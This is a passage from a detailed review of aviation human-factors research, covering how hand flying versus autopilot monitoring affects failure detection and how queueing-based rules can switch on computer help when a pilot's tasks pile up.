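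In a similar experiment, every participant tried all three modes. In the inactive runs, the stick worked normally until two seconds before the change, when the screen switched to a recorded error. Participants noticed the change within one second in about 70 percent of the active runs, but took three to five seconds to reach the same percentage in the other two modes.

Moving a disconnected stick therefore gave people most of the benefit of control in one experiment and apparently none in the other. Van den Eijkel reports that the controllers' speed was attributed to proprioception, but the inactive controllers were moving their hands too. The difference was that their movements had no real connection to the symbol's. That connection may be the more useful signal, although it would not explain why inactive controllers did so well in the first experiment.

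Wickens and Kessel used a two-dimensional pursuit task, in which the screen shows a moving target and a cursor that should follow it. Five people either controlled the cursor or monitored an autopilot that did so, and reported when the cursor began to respond differently. They detected changes faster when they were in control, but slightly less accurately, counting both false alarms and missed changes. Adding a second tracking task made detection worse in both modes, but making that task harder had no further effect.

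Because the same five people did both tasks, what they learned while controlling may have helped them when monitoring. In their follow-up, Kessel and Wickens used separate groups, with 18 male students in total (the abstract gives 16). Each student took part for six days, in two three-day sessions. The stick normally controlled a mixture of the cursor's speed and acceleration. During a simulated failure, it controlled almost entirely acceleration, so the person had to anticipate the cursor's movement much further ahead. Each trial lasted 150 seconds and contained about five failures, and the students pulled a trigger when they noticed one.

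This time, the controllers were faster and more accurate than the monitors. In a score combining speed and accuracy, the gap between them was about five times as large as in the earlier study. This was because the controllers did better than before, while the monitors did about as well.

The order of the sessions also mattered. Students who controlled the cursor for three days and then switched to monitoring were better monitors than students who started with monitoring. Practice alone does not explain the difference, because a group that monitored in both sessions did not improve. Practice at monitoring gave students only a small and temporary advantage when they took control. So some of the benefit of hand control may last after the person stops controlling by hand. If the same is true of pilots, they could get that benefit by practicing at quiet times, without flying an axis by hand during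 a busy approach.

Kessel and Wickens tested whether the feel of the stick was responsible. Their experiment, described in *Is Something Wrong?*, Gawron's (2019) review of failure-detection research for the MITRE Corporation, compared a stick that resisted movement with one that did not. Contrary to their prediction, people did not detect fewer failures, or detect them later, with the loose stick. This is evidence against resistance being the important cue, but other kinds of feel could still matter, because people can sense the position and movement of their hand even when a stick is loose.

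In another of their experiments, described in the same review, monitors got worse at detecting failures when they also did mental arithmetic, but not when they did a second tracking task. The reverse was true for people in control. Wickens and Kessel concluded that automation may change which mental resources a person needs without reducing the total demand. On an approach, reading a new chart and planning a descent are probably closer to arithmetic than to tracking. The late runway change that makes reprogramming such a burden may therefore also be a bad time to rely on a pilot's monitoring.

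### Landing an airliner in a simulator

In an airliner cockpit, pilots have many more instruments to watch and several tasks to do at once. *Pilot Failure Detection Performance with Three Levels of Fault Warning Information* (Vreuls, Barnebey and colleagues, 1968), a study for the FAA, examined landings in very poor visibility. Eighteen pilots from seven airlines, the FAA and the US Air Force each made 39 recorded approaches in a Boeing 720B simulator. They averaged almost 17,000 flying hours. The simulator did not move, and its frosted windows blocked the outside view. Each approach started with the autopilot in control.

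The autopilot could fail in either pitch or roll. In a passive failure, it stopped responding to its input signals. In a "softover" failure, it also slowly moved the column or wheel in the wrong direction. A pilot who noticed a failure was supposed to disconnect the failed axis and fly it by hand while the autopilot continued to fly the other. In 432 of the 702 approaches, two failures occurred at least 20 seconds apart, and the second affected the captain's instruments. If the captain needed those instruments to fly the failed axis by hand, the crew had to abandon the landing. The experimenters recorded a miss if the pilot did not notice a failure within 30 seconds.

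Vreuls and colleagues concluded that flying just one axis by hand made pilots worse at detecting faults than monitoring the full autopilot did. After a first failure had put them into this split-axis control, pilots frequently missed the second failure.

But the design does not isolate the effect of hand flying. Instrument failures during split-axis control always followed an autopilot failure on the same approach, while those under full automatic control never did. The pilot in split-axis control had just diagnosed a problem, disconnected part of the autopilot and taken over an axis. The aircraft was also closer to the ground. At the simulator's approach speed and angle, it descended roughly 10 feet per second, or about 200 feet in the 20-second interval alone. Any of these differences could have made the instrument failure harder to notice.

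The result is still useful because pilots can end up in split-axis control when an autopilot fails in one axis. The failure returns work to them close to the ground, when they are already busy. Its effect resembles that of clumsy automation, although the cause is a fault.

Monitoring was not reliable either. According to Gawron, the pilots missed 39 of the 216 passive autopilot failures, or 18 percent, but only 5 of the 216 softover failures, or 2 percent. Without a caution light, they took an average of 15.7 seconds to notice a passive failure and 7.2 seconds to notice a softover. Passive failures, unlike softovers, did not move the controls. The pilots did this badly even though they must have realized early that most approaches would include a failure.

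In *Detection by pilots of system failures during instrument landings*, Ephrath and Curry (1977) varied the participation mode directly, so it did not depend on an earlier failure. Arye Ephrath's doctoral thesis at MIT was *Pilot performance in zero-visibility precision approach* (1975), and his advisors included Renwick Curry and Lawrence Young. Ephrath and Young's later chapter also covers the cockpit experiment, so the two publications should not count as independent evidence.

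Fifteen professional pilots flew simulated approaches in zero visibility, from 12 miles out to touchdown. They monitored the autopilot in both axes, flew only the lateral axis by hand, flew only the pitch axis by hand, or flew both by hand. The wind was calm, moderate with gusts to 15 knots, or stronger with gusts to 30. The experimenters measured workload by the pilots' reaction times in a side task. In some approaches, the guidance failed and gradually led the aircraft off the correct path, either sideways or vertically.

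Workload was lowest when pilots only monitored and highest when they controlled the aircraft. They detected failures significantly faster in an axis the autopilot was flying than in one they were flying by hand. Van den Eijkel and Gawron both report that the pilots missed failures only in hand-flown axes.

Ephrath and Curry's own abstract and van den Eijkel's account of the later chapter both report that automation reduced workload. Gawron's review reports the opposite, that workload rose dramatically with the amount of automated control. The review's other results agree with the original, so this looks like a mistake in summarizing.

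The extra work of flying by hand does not fully explain the slower detection. Ephrath and Curry separated the effect of workload from that of participation mode and found that the mode itself had a dominant effect. Stronger gusts did lead to both higher workload and slower detection, and Wickens and Kessel wrote that Ephrath attributed the difference in his early results largely to the extra work of controlling.

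The flight director's steering commands are the most likely candidate. When an axis failed under hand control, the flight director commanded the pilot to steer away from the correct path. A pilot who followed the commands precisely would keep the display looking right while the aircraft drifted off course. To discover the failure, the pilot had to check another instrument, which showed the aircraft's position relative to the landing beam. The aircraft still responded normally to the controls, so the pilot felt nothing unusual.

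Wickens and Kessel argued in a 1979 article, which van den Eijkel quotes, that a gradual deviation of this kind does not require pilots to change how they control the aircraft, so the pilots probably learned little or nothing about the failure from proprioception. Ephrath's experiment therefore removed one of the main advantages of hand control.

The deviations were also very slow, at slightly more than one hundredth of a degree per second. The sideways failure took the aircraft about 1.25 degrees off course in 100 seconds, and the vertical failure took it 0.35 degrees off in 30 seconds. At comparable workloads, pilots took longer to notice the sideways failure, possibly because of the scale of the instruments. In the 1968 simulator, two marks on the display stood for 0.7 degrees vertically but 2 degrees sideways. If Ephrath's instruments were similar, the same angle would have moved the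 vertical pointer almost three times as far as the sideways one.

### Bainbridge's summary

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) summarized Ephrath and Young's chapter as finding that "overall control performance" was better with manual control of a single loop, but better with an autopilot in the complex environment of a cockpit simulator. She took this to suggest that computer help is best used when workload is high.

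She has the direction of both results right but appears to have the measure wrong. Control performance is how closely an aircraft, or a symbol on a screen, stays where it should be. The chapter's title refers to detecting failures, and van den Eijkel reports detection times and missed failures from it. These can differ greatly from control performance. An autopilot may follow a landing beam more precisely than any pilot could while the pilot fails to notice that the beam is faulty. If pilots notice failures sooner with an autopilot, that doesn't show that the autopilot flies better, although it may well do so.

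"Single loop" refers to a laboratory task in which a person has one error to correct and nothing else to do, not to a cockpit in which the pilot flies one axis and the autopilot handles the rest. Ephrath's simulator experiment included that cockpit arrangement, and pilots were slower to notice a failure in the axis they were flying. This result suggests that giving pilots one loop to fly would not keep them alert to failures, though someone who knew only Bainbridge's sentence, or the 2024 paraphrase of it in work on generative AI, might conclude that it would.

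Her inference about workload is reasonable, but the tracking task and the cockpit differed in more than workload. The failure changed how the symbol responded to the stick in the tracking task, whereas it changed the guidance in the cockpit. The people, the displays and the time available also differed. Designers cannot determine from this comparison alone how much work a pilot should have before automation starts to help.

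In the same paper, Bainbridge wrote that people who control a process by hand notice abnormal behavior in the variables they use for control, but may be no better than monitors at noticing changes in other variables. This fits Ephrath's pilots, who were watching the flight director when the evidence was on another instrument. She also warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for its effects until the problem is beyond control.

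### When the autopilot hides the problem

In February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP lost power on one engine at 41,000 feet. The crew noticed and tried to restart the engine, but left on the autopilot, which kept steering against the uneven thrust while the airspeed fell. When the captain disconnected it, the aircraft rolled over and dropped 30,000 feet before the crew regained control. US investigators concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. A pilot flying by hand would have had to make the growing correction.

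*Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues at Delft, 2025) tested whether this kind of masking delays detection. The experiment, also the basis of van den Eijkel's thesis, used 20 airline pilots and a moving simulator set up as a Piper Seneca, a small twin-propeller aircraft. The pilots thought they were there to judge the simulation's realism. The researchers asked them to talk as if a copilot were present and timed how long they took to mention that something was wrong.

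In one scenario, the left engine lost power over 60 seconds. The autopilot countered the roll by turning the control wheel to the right, and a pilot flying by hand had to make the same correction. In the other, ice buildup made the elevator, which controls pitch, less effective, so the nose tended to rise. The autopilot pushed the control column forward in response. After 92 seconds the column could go no further, and the aircraft would stall unless the pilot acted.

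Each pilot flew both scenarios twice, once by hand and once on autopilot, in varying order. The researchers added four other flights so that the pilots would be less likely to recognize the problems. Two of these had no failure, and two had blocked air-pressure sensors.

Pilots noticed the engine failure about equally quickly in both conditions, taking an average of 20.4 seconds on autopilot and 20.8 seconds by hand, with standard deviations of 9.2 and 7.6 seconds. For the ice, the averages were 77.7 seconds on autopilot and 69.8 by hand, both with standard deviations of about 15 seconds. That eight-second advantage for hand flying narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.058). The standard deviations come from the thesis, because the column headed "SD" in the published article contains medians.

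Pilots noticed the same problems through different cues when monitoring the autopilot and when flying by hand. When an engine failed while the autopilot was flying, 13 of the 20 pilots first noticed a drop in manifold pressure, an engine reading, and five noticed the falling airspeed. None mentioned the control wheel, although it was turning. When flying by hand, 13 noticed the aircraft's motion or their need to correct it, and seven noticed the engine reading. The autopilot hid some of the cues, but it probably also gave pilots more time to look at the instruments, and the two effects may have canceled out.

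All the pilots who flew by hand detected the icing problem because they repeatedly had to trim the aircraft nose-down (adjust it so that it would hold its pitch without constant pressure on the column). No instrument displayed the problem as directly. Of the 20 pilots who flew on autopilot, 12 detected it from the movement of the column, while the other eight noticed nothing until the aircraft began to stall.

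Pilots flying by hand did not always detect the ice early. Two realized there was a problem only when the aircraft started to stall, apparently because they had been unknowingly correcting for the ice. Wickens and Kessel had warned that a pilot who adapts smoothly can mask a failure almost as well as an autopilot.

The largest difference was between pilots who kept their hands on the column while the autopilot was flying and those who did not. Of the 13 who did, 11 noticed the ice before the stall, compared with one of the other seven. The median detection time was 69 seconds with hands on the column and 92 seconds without, a statistically significant difference. The pilots with their hands on the column were not controlling the aircraft, but they could feel what the autopilot was doing. Resting a hand on the column may therefore provide some of the information that comes with hand flying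 while requiring much less attention.

But the pilots chose where to put their hands. Those who held the column may have been more careful monitors in general, so holding it may not have caused their better monitoring. The cue also depends on back-driven controls, which move with the autopilot's commands. Van den Eijkel and colleagues note that most aircraft have such controls but that newer models increasingly use electronic ones that stay still.

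The experiment understates the difference between the two modes in one respect. The autopilot did not control the throttles, so even pilots using it had to manage speed by hand. This probably helped the five who noticed the engine failure from the airspeed. The pilots were also flying alone in an unfamiliar aircraft, without the alerts that a jet airliner would normally give for problems like these.

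### What reconciles the results

The experiments are easier to reconcile when the comparison includes what failed and where the evidence appeared.

| Experiment | What changed | Where the evidence was | Who noticed sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ephrath and Young, tracking | How the symbol responded to the stick | In the link between hand and symbol | People in control |
| Kessel and Wickens, tracking | How the cursor responded to the stick | In the link between hand and cursor | People in control |
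| Vreuls and colleagues, landing | The captain's instruments | On the instruments | Pilots monitoring the full autopilot, but the comparison is confounded |
| Ephrath and Curry, landing | The guidance toward the runway | On the beam indicator | Pilots monitoring the failed axis |
| van den Eijkel and colleagues, engine failure | Thrust on one side | In the aircraft's motion and on the instruments | No clear difference |
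| van den Eijkel and colleagues, ice | How the aircraft responded to the elevator | Mainly in the controls | Pilots flying by hand, by a small and uncertain margin |

People controlling the system did better when the failure changed how it responded to their inputs. They lost this advantage, or did worse, when the evidence was on an instrument they had less time to check. The icing result is especially useful because it involved a change in response like those in the tracking tasks, but with airline pilots in a cockpit. The effect was in the direction this explanation predicts, but it is too uncertain to be conclusive.

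According to Gawron, William Rouse proposed in 1981 that having to control helps a person detect failures if controlling provides cues that directly help with detection and the workload is low enough for the person to use them. Otherwise, controlling only takes attention away from looking for failures. Thomas Sheridan had similarly recommended in 1976 that the person monitor rather than steer when steering would leave little time for other displays with important evidence of a failure.

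Both conditions seem necessary, but the evidence for the second is weaker. Kessel and Wickens gave people in control a second tracking task. This made them worse at detecting changes, but they still did better than the monitors, so extra work alone did not reverse the advantage of hand control. A cockpit may impose a much greater load than two tracking tasks, or the type of failure may matter more than the load. To find out, researchers would have to test the same pilots in the same cockpit, at both low and high workload, with some failures that change the aircraft's response and others that change its guidance.

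It also remains unclear how much of Ephrath and Curry's result depended on the flight director. Their pilots followed faulty commands when they flew by hand, whereas the Delft pilots had no flight director in manual flight. If misleading commands were the main problem, hand flying would be less harmful without them, and only the delay from ordinary competition for attention would remain.

The results give little support for having pilots fly one axis by hand just to keep them involved. Flying an axis by hand can help the pilot notice failures that change the aircraft's feel or response in that axis. It is much less help in detecting a frozen instrument or a false guidance signal, and on a busy approach it takes time away from checking for them.

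All of these experiments may also have overstated how well people monitor an autopilot, because failures were so frequent. Kessel and Wickens's students had one about every 30 seconds, and the pilots in the 1968 study could expect one on nearly every approach. An airline pilot may watch an autopilot work correctly for years, and the experiments were too short to measure the complacency this can produce.

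## Giving tasks to the computer when a queue builds up

Pilots have to deal with fuel, hydraulics, navigation and radio calls whether they steer the aircraft themselves or watch an autopilot steer it. In the 1970s, William Rouse and his students at the University of Illinois studied whether a computer could take on some of this work when too much of it was waiting, and give it back once the backlog cleared. The pilot would not have to ask for help, which would avoid the set-up time that made Kirlik's autopilot not worth switching on. In their main experiment, the computer reduced delays most when people were flying by hand. But the participants were students, not pilots, and the computer never made a mistake.

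### Tasks as customers in a line

Rouse had contributed to an earlier Illinois project for the US Air Force. *Computer-Aided Decision-Making for Flight Operations* (Chien, Davis and colleagues, 1975) describes a program that detected and corrected failures in a simulated twin-jet fighter. A separate program, the Gremlin, jammed valves and pumps or set an engine on fire at an observer's command. Even in this simple simulation, a pilot who had to handle both the Gremlin and a side task was "more than occupied." The pilot and the correcting program could both operate the same equipment, so there had to be a way to decide which would fix each failure.

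Rouse (1975), in *Human interaction with an intelligent computer in multi-task situations*, considered whether the division of tasks between people and computers should be fixed in advance or change with the work. Rouse (1977), in *Human-Computer Interaction in Multitask Situations*, proposed that their responsibilities should overlap, so that either could do a given task. He used queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to work out what would happen.

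Rouse models the cockpit as a bank where customers arrive at unpredictable times, wait their turn and then occupy a teller for a while. The customers are events that need action, such as a fault in the fuel system, and the two tellers, which queueing theorists call servers, are the pilot and the computer. How long an event waits depends on how often events arrive, how long each one takes to handle and how many servers are available.

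Waiting times grow faster than workload. In the simplest textbook model, which has one server and random arrivals and service times, the average time from an event's arrival to its completion is s / (1 − ρ), where s is the average time needed to handle an event and ρ (rho) is the share of time the server is busy. If each event takes 6 seconds of work, the average is 12 seconds when the pilot is busy half the time, 30 seconds at 80 percent and 60 seconds at 90 percent. Extra work therefore causes little delay in cruise but a lot on approach, even before the pilot runs out of time.

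The order in which events are handled also matters. *Pilot Interaction with Automated Airborne Decision Making Systems* (Rouse, Chu and colleagues, 1976), a progress report to NASA, cites a classic result for keeping the total penalty for delay low. Each event's penalty per second of delay is divided by the time the event takes to handle, and the event with the highest result goes first. Suppose an engine problem adds 3 penalty points for every second until it is fixed and takes 6 seconds to fix, while a navigation problem adds 2 points per second and takes 2 seconds. Fixing the engine first gives a total of 34 points. Fixing the navigation first gives 28, even though the engine problem adds points faster.

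In the Illinois model, the pilot steers by hand as soon as steering is needed, interrupting any other task and then resuming it where it stopped. Steering therefore delays every other task.

Rouse simulated this arrangement on a computer. He varied the number of tasks, the time between events, the difference in speed between the person and the computer, how often each made errors and how much each knew about what the other was doing. According to the 1976 report, when they knew more about each other's actions, there were fewer conflicts over tasks and overall performance was better.

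A simple indicator can show the pilot what the computer is doing, but telling the computer what the pilot is doing is harder. Rouse and colleagues warned that a pilot who had to report every action and plan might spend more time on that than on the tasks themselves. This would also be clumsy automation, because reporting would add the most work when the pilot had the most to report. They concluded that the computer would need to infer what the pilot was doing from a model of how people notice events and choose between tasks.

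### How people managed without help

Rex Walden, one of Rouse's students, built a simulated cockpit to measure how quickly people dealt with events on their own. He and Rouse reported the results in *A queueing model of pilot decision making in a multi-task flight management situation* (Walden and Rouse, 1977) and in a journal article the next year, *A Queueing Model of Pilot Decisionmaking in a Multitask Flight Management Situation* (Walden and Rouse, 1978).

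The cockpit was a picture on a computer screen. The upper part had the usual flight instruments and a map of the route. A small circle moved along the route to show where the aircraft should be. A row of dials below the map covered subsystems such as the engines, fuel and hydraulics. The participant steered with one stick and set the speed with another.

A needle pointing straight down meant that a subsystem needed attention. The participant typed the subsystem's number on a keypad, and a list of numbered branches replaced the dials. One branch had a zero next to it, and typing that branch's number brought up the next list. After the last list, the dials returned with the fault corrected. The procedure imitated the checklists that pilots use to track down a malfunction.

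Walden varied how often events occurred and how difficult the route was to fly. When events were more frequent, they waited longer in the queue, but participants still took about the same time to deal with each one once they had started on it. Participants also made more checklist mistakes when events were more frequent.

Events also waited longer when people had to steer, but a harder route did not make the wait any longer than an easy one. Similarly, in Wickens and Kessel's tracking experiments, adding a second task hurt performance, but the difficulty of that task made no difference. If the same is true in an aircraft, relieving pilots of steering may help their other work more than making the steering easier.

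By contrast, participants made more false alarms, responding to a dial that needed no action, when the route was easy and events were rare. The Illinois researchers saw this as evidence that people perform worse when they have too little to do, and they took this into account when designing the computer's help.

### When to switch the computer on

Chu and Rouse, in *Pilot Decision Making in a Computer-Aided Flight Management Situation* (1978), argued against keeping the computer on all the time, even though events would wait least that way if it did the tasks as well as the pilot and running it had no downside. They expected the pilot to usually do the tasks better but sometimes lack the time, and they thought people needed moderate work to keep performing well over a long period. They therefore looked for a rule that would keep the penalty for delays low while holding the pilot's workload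 at a chosen level.

Their threshold policy adds up the waiting events, giving more weight to those where delay is more costly. For six subsystems, the total is

N = c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + ... + c₆n₆

where n₁ is the number of events waiting in the first subsystem and c₁ is the weight for that subsystem. If every weight is 1, N is simply the number of waiting events. If engine events have a weight of 3, a single engine event counts as much as three others.

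The computer switches on when N reaches an upper threshold, M, and off when N falls to a lower one, m. The gap between them keeps the computer from switching on and off with every event. The rule comes from research on queues in which a server can start and stop work. Rouse and colleagues noted that it resembles rules for managing a store's inventory. For one basic type of queue, the research had shown that the best rule is either to keep the server working until nothing is waiting or never to turn it off. Chu and Rouse set m to zero, so their computer kept working until no events needed attention.

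In scans of the paper's proceedings, NASA's *Fourteenth Annual Conference on Manual Control* (1978), the computer switches on when N > M and off when N < m. But N can't be less than zero, so with m at zero the computer would never switch off. The off condition must therefore be N ≤ m. The on condition is probably N ≥ M, although the 1976 progress report describes the underlying rule as "greater than M." The two versions of the on condition differ by only one event, but that is a large difference when the thresholds are as low as one or three.

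Chu and Rouse found their values of M by simulating 10,000 events in six subsystems. They looked for the thresholds that would keep the pilot busy about 70 percent of the time.

| Who is flying | M at the low event rate | M at the high event rate |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 7 | 3 |
| Pilot, by hand | 3 | 1 |

The low rate was one event a minute (0.0167 per second), and the high rate was one every 30 seconds (0.0333 per second). Chu and Rouse wrote that the rates were "uniform among the subsystems," which suggests that each of the six subsystems produced events at the stated rate.

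A rough calculation supports this reading. Suppose each subsystem produces a new event an average of 60 seconds after someone clears the last one, and each event takes 6 seconds of work. The standard formula for six sources and one server then gives an average of 9.8 seconds from an event's arrival to its completion. If the 60 seconds is cut to 30, the average rises to 14.5 seconds. Chu and Rouse's model produced almost the same figures, 9.73 and 14.71 seconds, for a pilot with a working autopilot and no computer help. If the rates had covered all six subsystems together, a service time chosen to match the low-rate figure would have given only about 11.6 seconds at the high rate.

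By the same calculation, the six subsystems would keep a pilot busy about 52 percent of the time at the low event rate and 81 percent at the high rate. With the autopilot flying and the low event rate, the pilot is therefore busy less than 70 percent of the time and needs no help, which would explain the threshold of seven. The computer never takes over a task at that threshold, because six subsystems with one event each can't produce a total of seven. This also suggests that the condition was N ≥ M, since under N > M a threshold of six would have been enough.

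Steering takes roughly another fifth of the pilot's time, judging by the control movements Chu and Rouse recorded. That brings the total to slightly above 70 percent at the low rate, where the threshold drops to three, and to about 100 percent at the high rate, where it drops to one.

### One sequence of events

This example uses made-up times to show how the rule works. All the weights are 1, each event takes the pilot or the computer 6 seconds to handle, and an event counts as waiting until one of them has finished it. When the computer switches on, it announces which event it will take, then waits 4 seconds before starting in case the pilot wants to take that event instead.

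At the start, an engine event occurs and the pilot begins the engine checklist. After 4 seconds the autopilot fails, so the pilot leaves the checklist to steer for 10 seconds. A fuel event occurs at 5 seconds and a hydraulic event at 10. The pilot returns to the checklist at 14 seconds and finishes it at 16.

Without the computer, the pilot then deals with the fuel until 22 seconds and the hydraulics until 28.

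With a fixed threshold of three, the computer stays off until the hydraulic event brings the total to three at 10 seconds. It announces the fuel event, starts on it at 14 seconds and finishes at 20. The pilot takes the hydraulic event at 16 seconds and finishes at 22. The computer stays on while the total drops to two and then one, and switches off at zero.

An adaptive threshold can bring help sooner. Suppose the threshold M drops from three to one whenever the pilot is steering. The computer then switches on at 5 seconds, when the fuel event occurs, and finishes handling it at 15 seconds. It next announces the hydraulic event, but the pilot becomes free at 16 seconds and handles that event instead.

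| Event | Seconds from arrival to completion, no computer | Fixed threshold | Adaptive threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Fuel | 17 | 15 | 10 |
| Hydraulics | 18 | 12 | 12 |
| Average | 17.0 | 14.3 | 12.7 |

With the fixed threshold, the fuel event waits 5 seconds for another event before the computer switches on. The adaptive threshold removes that delay because the computer responds to the pilot's steering as well as to the number of waiting events. If the condition were N > M, the fixed threshold would never switch the computer on in this example, because four events would have to be waiting.

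### The experiment with computer help

Yee-Yeen Chu tested the policy with eight male engineering students. After training, each completed sixteen runs in a version of Walden's cockpit. The aircraft responded like a Boeing 707. The autopilot flew perfectly in some runs and failed occasionally in others, and in the rest the student flew by hand. Subsystem events occurred at the low rate, at the high rate or not at all.

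The autopilot failed at random, on average every 160 seconds. After each failure, the aircraft turned away from its route by one degree per second. The student had to notice this, take control and fly back to within 800 feet of where the aircraft should have been. The autopilot then took over again.

The fixed policy used a threshold of three. The adaptive policy used three while the autopilot was flying and one when the student was steering. Chu and Rouse tested the adaptive policy only in runs with autopilot failures, because the steering passed between the student and the autopilot only in those runs.

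The computer used the students' own order of priority and never gave a false alarm, missed an event or made a mistake in a checklist. It inferred what the student was doing from the keypad and the stick, so the student didn't have to report anything to it. An on-screen message showed which subsystem the computer had taken over or was about to take over.

The table gives the average number of seconds from an event's arrival to its completion.

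| Who was flying | Event rate | No computer help | Fixed threshold | Adaptive threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working autopilot | Low | 9.71 | 9.82 | not tested |
| Working autopilot | High | 15.79 | 13.16 | not tested |
| Student, by hand | Low | 23.62 | 17.17 | not tested |
| Student, by hand | High | 27.81 | 19.19 | not tested |
| Autopilot with failures | Low | 14.25 | 12.84 | 10.68 |
| Autopilot with failures | High | 19.03 | 15.52 | 13.25 |

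The computer made the most difference when students flew by hand. At the high event rate, it cut the average wait by 8.6 seconds, or 31 percent. With a working autopilot and few events, it made practically no difference, as the simulations had predicted, since a pilot in that position needs no help. This is the opposite of clumsy automation, because the computer helped during busy periods and required no setup.

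Computer help reduced waiting times overall, and the effect was statistically significant. The adaptive policy's further reduction was also significant, even though its lower threshold applied only for the short periods when a student was recovering from an autopilot failure. At the high event rate, the adaptive policy cut the average wait by another 2.3 seconds. Work on generative AI paraphrased this result in 2024.

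The computer helped more than the averages show, because it was especially good at preventing long delays. When students flew by hand at the high event rate, the standard deviation of the waiting times fell from 28.64 seconds to 12.17 with the computer's help. In the runs with autopilot failures and frequent events, it fell from 21.16 seconds to 11.55 with the fixed threshold and 8.33 with the adaptive one. The computer came on only when events had started to pile up, so it mostly shortened the waits that would have been longest. Long waits are also the most likely to matter in an aircraft, where one fault that takes a minute to correct may be much worse than two that take 30 seconds each.

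### What the computer did not improve

Neither the computer's help with events nor how often events occurred made a consistent difference to how accurately the students flew. How far they strayed from the route depended only on whether they had a working autopilot, an unreliable one or none.

Chu and Rouse explained this by saying that pilots put steering first. An autopilot gives the pilot more time for the subsystems, so it improves both the steering and the handling of the subsystems. Help with the subsystems improves only their handling, because the pilot was already putting them aside to steer. The experimenters had told the students that steering mattered more, and the students evidently behaved accordingly. Wiener and Curry observed that real crews sometimes do the opposite, and for those crews, help with the other tasks might also improve the flying.

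Students rated the work as less effortful when the computer helped, but the adaptive policy did not significantly lower their effort ratings further. Chu and Rouse thought this was because the lower threshold applied so rarely, and because the students were too busy getting the aircraft back on course to notice that the computer was helping more often. Events still waited less under the adaptive policy, which is a reason not to judge an aid only by what pilots think of it.

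The students rated the computer as desirable and easy to work with, and said it had a moderate to large effect on their performance. When they were busier, they found it more useful but no harder to deal with.

Chu and Rouse (1979), in *Adaptive Allocation of Decisionmaking Responsibility between Human and Computer in Multitask Situations*, also found that the share of time a student was busy correlated highly with the student's effort ratings. This makes the 70 percent target more meaningful, because a computer can calculate that share and it is related to how hard people feel they are working. The correlation does not establish that 70 percent is the right target for a pilot.

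The queueing model was accurate when the autopilot was working, with every average within 1.1 seconds of the measured one. It was less accurate when students flew by hand. At the high event rate, it predicted an average wait of 32.87 seconds without help, compared with a measured 27.81, so it overstated the benefit of the computer by more than half (13.3 seconds instead of 8.6). Chu and Rouse had estimated the steering workload from the students' stick movements and called this a first approximation. A designer who relied on the model would still have judged correctly when help was worthwhile.

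### From a screen of dials to a cockpit

The largest difference between this experiment and an airliner is that the experiment's computer made no mistakes, so the students could safely trust it without checking its work. A pilot whose computer is occasionally wrong has to check some of what it does. If dealing with an event takes 6 seconds and checking the computer's work takes 2, the computer saves the pilot 4 seconds. If checking means going through the same list again, the computer saves no time. A lower threshold could then be a disadvantage, because it would give the pilot more of the computer's work to check when the pilot was busiest.

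Rouse had included computer errors in his earlier simulations, so the queueing approach does not require a perfect computer. But the simulations could not show how much real pilots would check the computer's work, or whether they would stop checking after a long run without errors.

The events were also unmistakable, because a needle pointed straight down and the participant only had to see it. In the experiments on hand flying and monitoring, the difficulty was in noticing that something was wrong, as with the pilots whose flight director slowly led them off course. A failure that neither the pilot nor the computer has recognized is not in the queue, so the threshold rule cannot trigger any help with it.

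Chu and Rouse also assumed that the tasks were independent. In an aircraft, one failure can cause several others. An engine failure may also stop a generator and a hydraulic pump, so that three events with a single cause arrive together. The threshold rule would respond quickly to these events, but a computer that handled them one at a time might remove evidence the pilot needed to work out what had happened.

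The effect of using students is harder to judge. Pilots have more practice at dividing their attention between tasks and might have had shorter queues to begin with, which would leave the computer less to do. They might also have been less willing to let a computer handle a hydraulic fault without looking at it themselves. The sample of eight was small, but each student was compared with himself, so differences in skill between students do not explain the results.

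Finally, the computer in the experiment took over short tasks that it could finish alone. The late runway change that makes flight management systems clumsy is different, because even if the computer entered the new approach when the pilot's queue grew long, both pilots would still need to know the new path and agree to it. The experiment supports automatic help with tasks that the pilot can safely ignore once the computer has them, but it is much weaker evidence for tasks that the pilot must still understand.

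### Later tests and other triggers

Chu and Rouse wrote in 1978 that they would next test the system in an aircraft simulator with regular pilots, but they do not seem to have published such a test. A later report from the NASA project, also called *Pilot interaction with automated airborne decision making systems*, mentions progress on full-scale simulators, but it is mainly about software to help crews choose and carry out procedures and about how people solve problems in changing situations.

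Chu's students had only experienced automatic help, so his experiment could not address Wiener and Curry's view that the operator should usually decide when the computer helps. Rouse went on to study who should decide. In *Studies of dynamic task allocation in an aerial search environment* (Morris, Rouse and Ward, 1988), people identified visual targets while doing a tracking task. They had no aid, an aid they could assign the identification to, or an aid that took it over automatically.

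*A quantitative model for adaptive task allocation in human-computer interfaces* (Rencken and Durrant-Whyte, 1993), from Oxford, is the most direct successor to the threshold policy. It kept the computer as a backup but replaced the fixed count of waiting events with a forecast. The system continually measured how fast the person worked and how many errors they made. Each time a task arrived, it predicted whether the person could finish all the current tasks before the next one came, and if not, the computer switched on.

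Suppose three tasks are waiting and the next should arrive in 15 seconds. Someone who needs 4 seconds per task will finish in 12, so the computer stays off, but someone who needs 6 will take 18, so the computer switches on. A fixed threshold of three tasks would treat both people the same way. With a forecast, the computer can also start helping before a queue has built up, which it could not do with Chu and Rouse's fixed threshold. But the forecast depends on predicting when the next task will arrive, and an approach controller's next instruction may be hard to predict. Rencken and Durrant-Whyte analyzed how sensitive their method was to prediction errors, and built it into a working surveillance system rather than a cockpit.

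*Modeling Supervisory Control in the Air Defense Warfare Domain with Queueing Theory*, by DiVita, Morris and Osga, applies queueing theory to another kind of supervision, naval air defense, where people also have to divide their attention between several tasks.

A weakness of all queue-based rules is that they count only the tasks a computer can detect. A captain deciding whether to divert because of bad weather may not touch a control for a minute. Chu's computer, which monitored the keypad and the stick, would have classified that captain as idle.

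Some later researchers tried to measure the person's workload more directly. *Performance Enhancement in an Uninhabited Air Vehicle Task* (2007) reports that help triggered by physiological measurements significantly improved people's performance in a complex task with uninhabited aircraft. In principle, such measurements can detect mental effort that involves no visible action. But they do not identify which task is causing the strain, so the computer needs another way to choose which task to take over.

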